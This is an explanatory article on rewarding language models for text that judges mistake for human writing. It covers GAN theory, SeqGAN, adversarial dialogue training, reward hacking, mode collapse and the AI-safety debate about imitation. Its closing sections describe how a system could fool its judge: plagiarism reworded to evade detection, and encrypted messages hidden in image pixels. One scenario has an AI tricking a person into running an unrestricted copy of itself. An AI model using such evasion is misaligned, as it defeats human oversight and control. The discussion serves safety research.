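# The Turing test as a training objective: rewarding language models for text that passes as human

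## What it means to reward text for passing as human

A language model is a program that writes text one word at a time, drawing each word from probabilities it has learned from examples. Developers usually train one by having it predict the next word in human writing. They can also have a judge decide whether a person or a machine wrote the model's text, and reward the model when the judge answers that a person did. The judge can be a person, a second neural network built for the task, or a large language model given instructions. Researchers began training text generators this way in the mid-2010s and returned to the method for large models in 2025 and 2026. A persistent problem is that a model can raise its score without writing as people do, by finding text that its particular judge mistakes for human writing.

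### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typewritten messages with both and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He forecast that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

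Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy would be to give the answers a person would naturally give, and said he would not work out the theory of the game. Yet a few pages later he describes a machine that deliberately gets sums wrong because perfect arithmetic would give it away. This is harmless in a thought experiment, but training a model to win the same game can reward it for giving wrong answers.

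Turing proposed the game as a test for a finished machine. He also discussed teaching a machine by reward and punishment, but there a teacher gives the rewards, and the interrogator comes in at the end. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the first text systems to use the judge's verdict as the reward, on the reasoning that good dialogue is dialogue nobody can tell from a human's. A machine that takes the test once has to converse like a human to pass, but one that is scored by the same judge over many attempts can pass by learning what that judge accepts.

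### Predicting the next word, and how errors compound

Why would anyone want a judge, when predicting human text works so well? The usual answer starts from how prediction works. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text y is the product of these:

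P(y) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model to make example texts as probable as possible. In practice, this means minimizing the sum of −log P over each next token (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers call this supervised fine-tuning when the model has already learned from a huge body of general text.

During this training the model predicts the next token of a human-written text, but when it generates text, it continues from its own earlier words. A slightly odd word creates a context less like those the model saw in training, which makes the next word more likely to be odd too. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) show that if the model's average error per token on human contexts is ε,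 its total error over T tokens of its own writing lies between Tε, if mistakes don't lead to more mistakes, and T²ε in the worst case.

Arora and colleagues then measured how errors compound in a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which continued 50-token openings to a length of up to 512 tokens. Total error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length. Compounding added about 61% to the error when the model always took its most probable next token, and about 39% when it sampled at random from its probabilities. Nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so they used a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same source, in place of the human writer. They also acknowledge that researchers still dispute how much exposure bias harms generated text.

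The effect persists in newer models. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that had been trained on the written reasoning of larger models. They compared its next-token probabilities after its own text with those after its teacher's text, and the gap widened as the text got longer. The gap measures drift but doesn't show that each instance of drift is a mistake. Maximum likelihood training doesn't detect this drift because it doesn't evaluate the model's own text, which is all a judge evaluates.

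### Generator and discriminator

The mathematics of training against a judge comes from work on images. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks together. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side improving because the other does.

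For text, let p(y) be the probability that a human writes y and q(y) the probability that the generator does. The discriminator's output D(y) lies between 0 and 1, and its training maximizes

V = average over human texts of log D(y) + average over generated texts of log(1 − D(y))

The left-hand term is highest when human texts score near 1, and the right-hand term is highest when generated texts score near 0. With its sign reversed, V is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classifiers, as *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes. The generator is trained to lower V.

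The best possible discriminator for a given generator takes only a few lines to find. A single text y contributes

p(y) log D(y) + q(y) log(1 − D(y))

to V. The slope of this with respect to D(y) is p(y)/D(y) − q(y)/(1 − D(y)). The curve bends downward everywhere, so its peak is where the slope is zero, which gives

D*(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y))

A text that humans write three times as often as the generator does gets 3/4. Classifiers normally compute a number called the logit, log(D/(1 − D)), before squeezing it into a probability. Since 1 − D* equals q/(p + q), the denominators cancel:

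log( D*(y) / (1 − D*(y)) ) = log( p(y) / q(y) )

So even a perfect discriminator doesn't measure whether a text is good or true. It measures how much more often people write it than this generator does, and the same text will get a different score as soon as the generator changes. (In conversation, everything here is conditional on the prompt, which the discriminator reads along with the reply.)

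Goodfellow and colleagues substituted D* into V and found that the generator then minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, a measure of distance that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. When they are identical, D* is 1/2 for every text. They also proved that training reaches this point if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every round, the generator moves in small enough steps, and both can take any mathematical form. Real networks do not meet these conditions. The proof requires convexity, roughly a landscape with a single valley, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the result therefore does not apply to deep networks, whose training adjusts parameters rather than the distribution itself.

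### From a score to an update

With images, the discriminator can pass its verdict back as a derivative: make this pixel a little darker and the score goes up. Words allow no such nudge, because nothing lies a little way between "cat" and "dog". Text systems mostly use a policy gradient instead. The model samples a reply y to a prompt x, the judge returns a reward r, and training moves the model's parameters in the direction

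(r − b) × gradient of log P(y | x)

where b is a baseline, often the average reward. Replies that beat the baseline become more probable and the rest become less so. In the simplest version one number has to serve for every token in the reply, which is thin instruction. Turing saw the problem in 1950: a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can receive no more information than the number of them, and a child who had to learn a poem that way would end up very sore.

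Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the version most common in recent work on large models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical problems. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt (64 in those experiments), and a reward model scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.75, 0.75, 0.33 and 0.33 would become +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO also limits how far one update can shift the probability of any token.

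Many set-ups add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and a fixed reference model. This divergence is the average, over the trained model's own text, of the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree. Training multiplies the divergence by a coefficient β, which was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and subtracts the result from the objective. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward is still informative. Lambert reports that many set-ups for training reasoning have dropped it. Dropping it can harm training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed when the reward came only at the end of each attempt, though these were controlled tests on models trained from scratch, which lack the good starting point of a pretrained model.

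Two failures are common in this field. In reward hacking, a model raises its measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In mode collapse, a model's output narrows to a few kinds of text that score well. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of mode collapse in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", and traced it to training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator.

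### Brief replies and long ones

A simple example shows both failures. Suppose every reply to some message is either brief or long. Humans reply briefly 60% of the time and at length 40% of the time. The model is too wordy, replying briefly only 20% of the time and at length 80% of the time. The optimal discriminator assigns a brief reply a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 of being human, and a long one 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33.

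Suppose we freeze that discriminator and train the model on its scores. The wordy model scores 0.42 on average. A model that matched humans exactly would average 0.58, and one that always replied briefly would average 0.75, the highest any policy can reach. Training therefore pushes the model past the human mix of replies to only brief ones. The discriminator's scores were correct at first, because brief replies were a sign of a human, but that stopped being true once the model had learned to produce them. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) includes a lemma giving the general result that, against a fixed discriminator, a generator that puts all its probability on the top-scoring outputs is optimal.

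The natural remedy is to retrain the discriminator on what the model writes now. *DeepSeekMath* did something similar with its reward model in one variant of GRPO, on the grounds that an old reward model may no longer be fit to supervise a changed generator. Here is what the optimal discriminator does at four different stages:

| Model's share of brief replies | Score for brief | Score for long | Reply that now pays |
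|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.33 | brief |
| 100% | 0.375 | 1 | long |
| 0% | 1 | 0.29 | brief |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |

Retraining the discriminator after the collapse reverses the incentive and pushes the model back toward long replies. If the model moves too far before the next retraining, it ends up writing only long replies, and the incentive reverses again. The generator and discriminator never settle in this cycle, even though each discriminator is perfect for the generator it learned from. Small steps avoid this, because brief replies score higher whenever their share is below 60%, and long replies score higher whenever it is above. The model could also get stuck writing only brief replies, because a policy gradient can only reinforce what the model samples. If it has entirely stopped writing long replies, it will never receive the score of 1 that they would earn.

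A KL penalty is of limited help. With the original wordy model as the reference, the best policy multiplies each reply's probability under that model by e^(reward/β) and rescales. At β = 0.04, more than 99.9% of replies are still brief. At about β = 0.23, the model would match the human mix, but nothing in the training identifies that value as the right one.

In theory, a frozen discriminator is enough if the reward is its logit rather than its probability and β is 1. The multiplier is then p/q, which is 3 for brief replies and 0.5 for long ones, so the old shares of 20% and 80% become exactly 60% and 40%. But this requires an exact discriminator. A real one is estimated from a finite sample and is most reliable on text like what it has seen, and training moves the generator away from such text.

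### Why 50% is the target

In a forced choice, the judge sees one human text and one generated text and must say which is human, as in Turing's test. The fooling rate is how often the judge picks the generated text. If the model's distribution is identical to the human one, no judge can do better or worse than chance, so the fooling rate is 50%.

A model that fools a judge 70% of the time can be as unlike human writers as one that fools the judge 30% of the time. In the example, the judge always picks the briefer reply as human and tosses a coin when the two are alike. The original wordy model fools this judge 30% of the time, the mark Turing set in his forecast. After training against the frozen discriminator, the model is always brief and fools the same judge 70% of the time, but its share of brief replies has moved from 40 points below the human figure to 40 points above it. A new judge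 who knew the model's habit would pick out the human 70% of the time, as often as the old judge did before training.

Whether a score above 50% counts as a pass depends on the definition. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) names training on such a test as an open direction. Under its first definition, an imitator passes when the judge is right at most half the time plus a small margin ε. That bound is one-sided, so the always-brief model would pass in front of the old judge. The paper also defines a stricter standard, under which the imitator's whole distribution of outputs must be close to the target's in every context. The always-brief model fails that standard, but the paper points out that nobody can test it in practice because the number of possible contexts is unlimited. Experimenters can measure how often a model fools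 a particular judge, and language models have sometimes reached the human level in tests with human judges. The 50% mark applies only when the judge must choose which of two texts is human. When a judge sees one text at a time, the model's fooling rate should be compared with how often that judge accepts real human text, since a judge who calls everything human would be "fooled" every time.

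## 2014–2017: the first text generators trained to fool a discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their image generator entirely by backpropagation, a calculation that works backward through a network to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the final score. With text, the calculation fails at the step where the generator chooses a word. Suppose a generator gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, and writes the more probable word. Raising "cat" to 61% leaves the text unchanged, so the discriminator's score stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and backpropagation can't be used to find which changes would improve the score.

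Text researchers used discriminators to test generators before anyone trained a generator on them. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) used a classifier to grade generated sentences, and explained that they couldn't easily use it in training because choosing a word is a discrete step. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* suggested three ways around this problem: use a policy gradient, replace the choice of a word with a continuous approximation, or have the generator produce continuous values and decode them into words afterward. Researchers in 2016 and 2017 mostly worked on the first two.

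Besides exposure bias, researchers had another reason to train generators against a discriminator. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, argued that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective when the goal is natural-looking samples. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, made the point in terms of the Turing test. Maximum likelihood training scores a generator on the probability it assigns to human texts. Passing a Turing test depends instead on how probable the generator's own texts are as human writing. A model can assign fairly high probability to human sentences and still write many sentences that no person would.

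### SeqGAN

SeqGAN treats writing as a series of moves in a game, where the words so far are the position and the next word is the move. The discriminator can only score finished text, so the problem is how much credit each word deserves. Yu and colleagues solved it much as Go programs judge a position, by playing the game out to the end many times. Training goes like this:

1. Pretrain the generator on human text with maximum likelihood. The generator is a small recurrent network, which handles text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary of what came before.
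2. Sample texts from the generator, and train the discriminator to separate them from an equal number of human texts.
3. Have the generator write a new text.
4. For each word in it, keep everything up to and including that word and have the generator finish the text N times. These completions are called rollouts.
5. Average the discriminator's scores for the N finished texts, and use the result as the reward for that word. The last word needs no rollouts, because the text is already complete.
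6. Update the generator with a policy gradient, using each word's own reward.
7. After one or more such updates, collect fresh samples, retrain the discriminator on them, and go back to step 3.

In symbols, the reward for the word at position t is

Q(y_t) = (1/N) × [D(rollout 1) + … + D(rollout N)]

If four rollouts from a line that begins "the moon" score 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the reward for the word "moon" is their average, 0.35. A different word in the same place might lead to better endings and get a higher reward.

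Yu and colleagues first tested this on an artificial language. They used a recurrent network with random parameters, which they called the oracle, to produce 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens each. Because the oracle's probabilities are known exactly, they could also use it to score the trained generators' output. The score is the average negative log probability that the oracle assigns to a generator's sequences, so lower is better. Random tokens scored 10.31, maximum likelihood 9.04 and SeqGAN 8.74. A policy gradient scored 8.95 when its reward was BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words a text shares with a set of reference texts. The learned discriminator therefore made a better reward than a fixed formula. But the score ignores variety, so a generator that always repeated the oracle's most probable sequence would get the best possible score.

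SeqGAN was then trained on 16,394 Chinese quatrains of 20 characters each, and 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged 60 poems one at a time. The experts accepted 42% of the maximum likelihood poems as human, 54% of SeqGAN's and 60% of the real ones. Because they saw each poem on its own, the benchmark is the 60% rate for real poems, and SeqGAN closed about two thirds of the gap between maximum likelihood and that rate. This is a good result for 2016, though it rests on 20 very short poems from each source. SeqGAN also beat maximum likelihood on paragraphs from Barack Obama's speeches (BLEU on three-word runs rose from 0.519 to 0.556) and on folk tunes, but those tests used no human judges.

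### Dialogue with the Turing test as the objective

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to conversation. Their generator read the two previous utterances and wrote a reply. Their discriminator read the whole exchange and estimated the probability that a human had written the reply, which served as the generator's reward. They pretrained the generator by maximum likelihood on OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles. Models trained this way tended to give dull, generic and repetitive answers, and earlier attempts to fix this had used handwritten rewards for properties such as coherence. Li and colleagues argued that no list of such properties could cover everything that makes a conversation good, but that rewarding replies for being indistinguishable from a human's would.

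In their simplest version, every word in a reply gets the same reward. They explain the trouble with an example. Asked "what's your name", a person answers "I am John" and the model answers "I don't know". The discriminator gives the model's reply a low score, and training makes all three of its words less likely, including "I", which was a perfectly good way to start. Their remedy, reward for every generation step (REGS), scores each partial reply separately. They tried two ways of getting those scores:

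- **Rollouts**, as in SeqGAN, with five completions for each partial reply. A 20-word reply then requires 100 complete replies, and Li and colleagues had to spread the sampling over eight graphics processors.
- **A discriminator trained on fragments** as well as on finished replies. Fragments of one reply share their opening words, which leads to overfitting, so they used only one random fragment from each reply. This was much faster, but the discriminator became less accurate.

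Rollouts worked better when time allowed.

Even with a pretrained generator, training on the discriminator's reward alone broke down within a few hours. Li and colleagues explained that if the generator happens to get worse and the discriminator learns to identify its replies every time, the low rewards indicate that the replies are bad but not what a good reply would be. The generator is very unlikely to produce a good one by chance. So they also gave it the real human reply to each message, with a reward of 1, which they note is equivalent to maximum likelihood training. The finished system alternates between this and training on the discriminator's reward, with five discriminator updates for each generator update.

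The human evaluation compared the adversarial model with an earlier system by the same researchers. The earlier system generated many candidate replies and favored those from which another model could best predict the original message, to filter out replies that would fit any message. Three crowd workers judged each of 200 items. On single replies, they preferred the adversarial model 62% of the time and the earlier system 18%, with 20% ties. On three-turn conversations that each system held with itself, they preferred the adversarial model 72% of the time and the earlier system 10%, with 18% ties.

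These margins are large, but the workers were choosing the better reply, not guessing which one a human wrote. Although the training objective came from the Turing test, no person acted as the interrogator. One published sample illustrates the improvement. To the line "tell me how long have you had this falling sickness?", the maximum likelihood model replied "i'm not a doctor", and the adversarial model with rollouts replied "A few months, I guess."

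The same method did not clearly improve machine translation. Li and colleagues suspected that adversarial training helps most in tasks with many acceptable answers, such as conversation, because a model's output can differ most from what people write in those tasks.

### Letting the gradient through

The other approach keeps backpropagation and softens the choice of a word. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016), in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, start from a mathematical fact about sampling. A network gives each possible word i a number h_i, which the softmax function turns into a probability. Drawing a word from those probabilities is equivalent to adding a random number g_i, from what is known as the Gumbel distribution, to each h_i and taking the word with the highest total. They replace "take the highest" with

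y = softmax((h + g)/τ)

The result is a blend, such as 90% "cat" and 10% "dog", and a small change in h now produces a small change in y. The temperature τ controls how mixed the blend is. Near zero it is almost a single word, and at very high values every word has an equal share. τ fell from 5 to 1 during training. The only test used a toy language of arithmetic strings like x + x − x/x, at most 12 characters long. Some of the output came close to the training strings, but much of it broke the grammar.

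*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) passes the generator's probabilities directly to the discriminator, without sampling. The model generated 32-character snippets with frequent spelling errors, and the paper leaves open whether the method would work beyond toy models.

With this set-up, a discriminator can easily separate real from generated text without learning anything about language, because real text has exactly one word or character in each position, while generated text has a blend. Rajeswar, Subramanian and colleagues (2017), who used the same set-up in *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*, recognized this problem and relied on the Wasserstein objective to reduce its effect. Under this objective, the discriminator gives each text an unbounded score instead of a probability, and training widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated text. A penalty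 keeps the score from changing too steeply between one text and another, so the generator still gets a usable gradient when the discriminator separates the two well. They still wrote that adversarial text generation lagged far behind likelihood methods.

Press, Bar and colleagues (2017), in *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training*, used this objective to train a recurrent generator from scratch, one character at a time. On full 32-character sequences, the plain version produced strings of repeated letters and question marks. They got it to work by combining three changes:

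- a curriculum that starts with sequences of one character and gradually lengthens them to 32;
- a mixture of all lengths up to the current maximum in every batch;
- "teacher helping", which gives the generator real text and has it supply only the last character.

The curriculum alone failed. At length 5, about 80% of the generated words also occurred in held-out news text, but at length 32 only 27% did. With all three changes, the figure was 88%, compared with 64% for the model in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. For four-word sequences, the two models scored 3.8% and 0.4%, respectively. Typical output was "Researchers have played people a", which has real words in a roughly English order. Press and colleagues admit that teacher helping may bring back exposure bias, because the generator again continues human text instead of its own.

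A discriminator can also avoid the discrete step by taking the generator's internal states as input instead of its words. In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) trained a discriminator to detect from these states whether the generator was following human text or continuing its own. They trained the generator with maximum likelihood as usual, but also rewarded it for making the two cases look alike. Prediction of single characters in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, improved slightly, from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, but training took three times as long. They found no difference in predicting whole words.

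### When the discriminator wins too easily

Goodfellow and colleagues' proof assumes an optimal discriminator in every round, but in practice such a discriminator can leave a text generator with nothing to learn from. If every generated text scores about 0.01, the policy gradient's baseline is also about 0.01, so the update is close to zero.

When Yu and colleagues cut pretraining to 20 passes over the data, far short of the roughly 150 that maximum likelihood needed to level off, the generator wrote almost at random, the discriminator confidently rejected everything, and progress was slow and unstable. When they updated the generator many times between rounds of discriminator training, it improved quickly at first, but then the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading, much as a frozen discriminator's do. Retraining the discriminator after each pass of generator training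 kept the process stable.

Lamb and colleagues used two fixed rules to keep the generator and discriminator in balance. They passed the discriminator's gradient to the generator only when the discriminator's accuracy was above 75%, and they stopped training the discriminator whenever its accuracy rose above 99%.

In *Adversarial Feature Matching for Text Generation*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2017) changed the generator's goal from fooling the discriminator to matching the statistics of 900 features that the discriminator extracts from real sentences. They had found policy gradients too noisy, so they used a continuous approximation. Matching features gives the generator a useful training signal even when the discriminator easily rejects its sentences. It also discourages mode collapse, since a few repeated sentences can't reproduce the variation in real ones. On a mix of novels and scientific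 abstracts, their model beat SeqGAN on BLEU. But the discriminator still gave its sentences only about a 5% chance of being real, and some made little sense, such as "this problem achieves less interesting choices of convergence guarantees on turing machine learning".

MaliGAN, which Che, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, changes how the score becomes an update. It weights the generator's own samples by r = D/(1 − D), which is p/q when the discriminator is optimal. The weighted samples stand in for human text, and the generator can learn from them in something close to maximum likelihood training. The weight on sample i within a batch is

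r_i / (r_1 + … + r_m) − b

where m is the number of samples and b is a baseline. Dividing by the batch total deals with the vanishing reward. Suppose four texts score 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The raw scores hardly differ, but the shares of the total are about 12%, 12%, 25% and 51%, so the best of a bad batch still stands out. GRPO's comparison of each answer with its group has a similar effect.

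For longer sentences, Che and colleagues also took the opening words from a human text and had the generator write only the ending, shortening the human part as training went on. On the Penn Treebank, the full method lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text, from 138.2 to 123.8. On Chinese poems with five-character lines, BLEU on two-character sequences rose from 0.693 under maximum likelihood to 0.763, while SeqGAN scored 0.739. The baselines were small one-layer networks trained on small datasets, where maximum likelihood overfits easily, and Che and colleagues attributed part of the gain to less overfitting. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tested whether gains like these remained when likelihood training was better tuned.

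### Using a classifier as the test

In adversarial evaluation, a discriminator scores a finished generator and plays no part in training it. Bowman and colleagues had two models fill in missing words at the ends of sentences from novels. One was an ordinary language model, and the other generated each sentence from a numerical summary of the whole. A separate language model assigned the two sets of sentences about the same probability, but classifiers trained to spot the artificial endings found a difference. The better classifier was right 89% of the time on the ordinary model and 86% on the other, both far above the 50% target. The ordinary model's endings were easier to spot partly because it often used stock phrases such as "he said".

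Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, tried the method on Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggests answers to emails. Their discriminator distinguished Smart Reply's responses from human ones 62.5% of the time. It detected two weaknesses that people had already noticed in the system, a skewed distribution of lengths and overuse of stock phrases like "Thank you". But it relied too much on length, favoring long replies even when they made no sense. Among replies of the same length, it ranked rarer wording higher, such as "Ya" above "Yes", which is not obviously better. Kannan and Vinyals said they had no evidence that a model that fools the discriminator would also do better with human judges.

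A high fooling rate can mean that the classifier is bad. A classifier that guesses at random is wrong half the time, which would give any generator a perfect result. Li and colleagues therefore tested their classifiers on cases with known answers. A sound classifier should be right 50% of the time when both classes contain human dialogue or both contain machine dialogue. It should be right every time when distinguishing human dialogue from random utterances, or real replies from the lines that came just after them. A simple word-based classifier missed these targets by an average of 23 percentage points, and the best one they built missed by 15. They used a neural network with an average error of 19 points for their main results because it needed no hand-designed features.

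They added another check to catch generators that fool the evaluator by being erratic. It measures how accurately a classifier can separate a model's replies from human replies picked at random from other conversations. Low accuracy is a bad sign because it means the model's replies have little to do with what came before.

| Generator | Evaluator wrong (50% = indistinguishable) | Told apart from random human replies |
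|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, searching for the most probable reply | 3.7% | 94.2% |
| Maximum likelihood, most probable word each time | 4.9% | 94.5% |
| Maximum likelihood, random sampling | 37.2% | 67.9% |
| Earlier system, favoring replies that predict the message | 7.3% | 95.3% |
| Earlier system, penalizing commonplace replies | 9.0% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial, one reward per reply | 8.0% | 94.5% |
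| Adversarial, reward for every word | 9.8% | 95.2% |

Random sampling had by far the highest fooling rate, but its replies were sometimes irrelevant or ungrammatical, a problem reflected in the last column. Of the remaining models, the adversarial one with a reward for every word did best, though the evaluator still identified its replies as machine-written about nine times in ten. It beat the earlier system that favored replies predicting the message by only 2.5 points, and the evaluator was off by 19 points on average in cases with known answers. The evaluator also had much the same design as the discriminator the model had trained against, so it may have missed some of the same flaws. The human preferences are much stronger evidence that the replies improved.

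## Is an AI trained to pass as human safe? The argument since 2015

The researchers who first trained text generators against discriminators wanted better text. From about 2015, people concerned with AI safety took up the same idea because they expected very capable systems to pursue their objectives in ways nobody intended. They didn't know how to write down a safe objective, and imitating a trustworthy person looked like a good substitute, since a system that no judge can tell from such a person should act as that person would.

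### The case for imitation

A forum writer called Houshalter gave a simple version of the argument in *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*. An AI rewarded whenever a person approves of its answer may learn to deceive that person. Houshalter proposes using two AIs. The first answers questions and tries to make its answers look human, aiming only for a better than even chance that people will accept each one. The second has more computing power and estimates the probability that a person wrote the answers. It learns only from correct human answers, so getting a hard question right doesn't give the first AI away, but a strange or inhumanly clever answer does. Houshalter compares this to deciding whether a chimpanzee made a tool, since a chimp could roughly sharpen the end of a stick but couldn't neatly tie a stone to a shaft.

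One commenter replied that this was simply adversarial training and didn't need the separate goal of answering correctly. If the discriminator compares the AI's answers with successful human ones, the AI has to succeed to fool it. The commenter added that the method won't help with problems that people have almost no chance of solving.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, took up the idea in 2016. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that a system could aim to do what a trusted person would have done after some time to think. Citing the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, they argued that a system that actually met this target would do no worse than the trusted person would if given the system's capabilities. The hard part is finding an objective that always gives better imitation a better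 score, and they named Goodfellow and colleagues' discriminator as one possible solution.

In principle, this target includes moral behavior. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) treats having human values as a special case of being indistinguishable from a human in behavior, and describes an earlier proposal for a "Moral Turing Test" along those lines. But people's morals vary, and some of Houshalter's commenters asked what would happen if the AI imitated Hitler. Houshalter answered that it would at least lack superhuman abilities, and that designers could pick a better person to imitate. Another commenter pointed out that killing a great many people doesn't take superhuman abilities.

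Developers could also train an imitator by ordinary prediction. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an article on the explainer website Arbital, compares this with adversarial training. In adversarial training, a discriminator can recognize outright failure. For example, if people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the generator doesn't, the discriminator can check the grid. A predictor's score depends on the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, and it's hard to tell from that score alone whether the predictor is any good.

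Adversarial training also requires less of the imitator than prediction does, because the imitator only has to act like the person. Suppose someone picks two large prime numbers in secret and writes down their product. A generator can easily do the same, but a predictor has to give every number the right probability. To do that, it has to recognize which numbers are products of two primes, which may be much harder.

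### Systems that can't quite match a human

Most real systems will imitate people imperfectly, and an imperfect imitator may do something useless because that is the closest it can get to human behavior. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over much as the person does. Stacking them slowly would be useful, but the person never does that, so the robot's best imitation is to knock them over every time.

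A discriminator would reward the robot more for always failing than for stacking slowly. The optimal discriminator gives slow stacking a score of 0, because no human does it. If the robot always fails, each failure scores 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or about 0.048. In a forced choice between the robot and a person, a robot that always fails fools the judge 2.5% of the time, because the person also fails 5% of the time and the judge then has to guess, while a robot that stacks slowly never fools the judge. Maximum likelihood training has the same problem, since slow stacking never appears in the examples, so the objection applies to imitation in general. A language model could similarly respond to a hard question by copying the minority of people who get it wrong or give up.

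In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposed a repair in which the human also imitates the machine. It involves Hugh, a human; Arthur, the AI in training; and Eva, the discriminator. Each round goes like this:

1. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task.
2. Eva guesses which attempt is whose.
3. Arthur adjusts his behavior to look more like Hugh.
4. Hugh adjusts his to look more like Arthur, but he must always complete the task.

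In the block example, Eva would first learn that the fast stacker is Hugh. Hugh would then slow down to 10 seconds, which Arthur could match. Failing would no longer help Arthur, because Hugh never fails and Eva can recognize failure.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's posts, applies this to a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. Eva may adopt the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. An AI trained on that rule chases stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. The human can prevent this by not collecting stars. Christiano also advises training Eva against all of Arthur's past strategies, because if she responds only to the latest one, the two can keep cycling through the same strategies, like the generator that alternated between short and long replies.

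The repair only works for tasks that Hugh and Arthur can both do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur doesn't learn to move. Hugh also has to understand what gives him away, which could be very difficult if the discriminator is a large neural network. Christiano suggested that AI assistants could help him, and presented the scheme as a partial solution with many practical challenges. The repair applies only to adversarial training, because it relies on Eva's verdicts.

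Even when a system could match a human, imitation may be an inefficient way to do a job. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an engineer designing a new jet engine. To imitate the engineer, a system may need a detailed model of human psychology, which could be much harder to learn than engineering. Christiano considered this inefficiency the key problem with imitation. It applies to every method of imitation, and it matters for safety because developers have little reason to use a safe method that needs far more resources than the alternatives.

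### Flaws that the judge can't find

Taylor and colleagues point out that a discriminator which understands grammar but not content will teach the generator only to write grammatically. A more capable discriminator would fix that. Other flaws are harder to fix because they take much less work to produce than to detect.

A system can plagiarize without being caught, even by a judge more intelligent than it is. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has to write original novels and instead copies one, rewording it just enough to defeat a text search. A person who saw the two books side by side would notice at once. But the system needs only one book to copy, while a judge who doesn't know which one it used has to compare the result with every possible source. A copied picture can also pass as original if the judge has never seen the source.

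When a judge rates work for quality, the system could help the judge catch cheating by submitting a report on how it produced the work. For a novel, the report could list the books the system drew on. Taylor and colleagues note that nobody knows what such a report should contain in general, since it would have to expose kinds of cheating that no one has thought of. A further difficulty in adversarial training is that the discriminator must guess which work came from the generator, and showing it the generator's internal workings would give away the answer.

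Steganography, the hiding of secret messages, is even harder to catch. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that generates pictures of cats and a judge that checks them for secret messages to a third party. The third party has published an encryption key that anyone can use to encrypt a message only the third party can decrypt. The system encrypts its message and hides it in the last binary digits of the pixel values. Changing these digits makes no visible difference to the picture, and Taylor and colleagues assume the digits would otherwise be random. Encrypted text looks random too, so the judge can't tell which pictures contain messages without breaking the encryption.

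Houshalter and a critic in the comments disagreed about how much this matters. Houshalter had given the judge more computing power, and the critic replied that the judge would need exponentially more. Houshalter thought any request for encryption would expose the AI immediately. The critic then described Bob, whose public key is already on the internet. Bob suspects the AI may be sending him stock tips, so he tries his private key on its pictures. The AI anticipates this and hides real tips in them, along with messages that trick Bob into running an unrestricted copy of it. Houshalter found this very unlikely, partly because the last digits in real images aren't perfectly random, so a judge might detect the change statistically.

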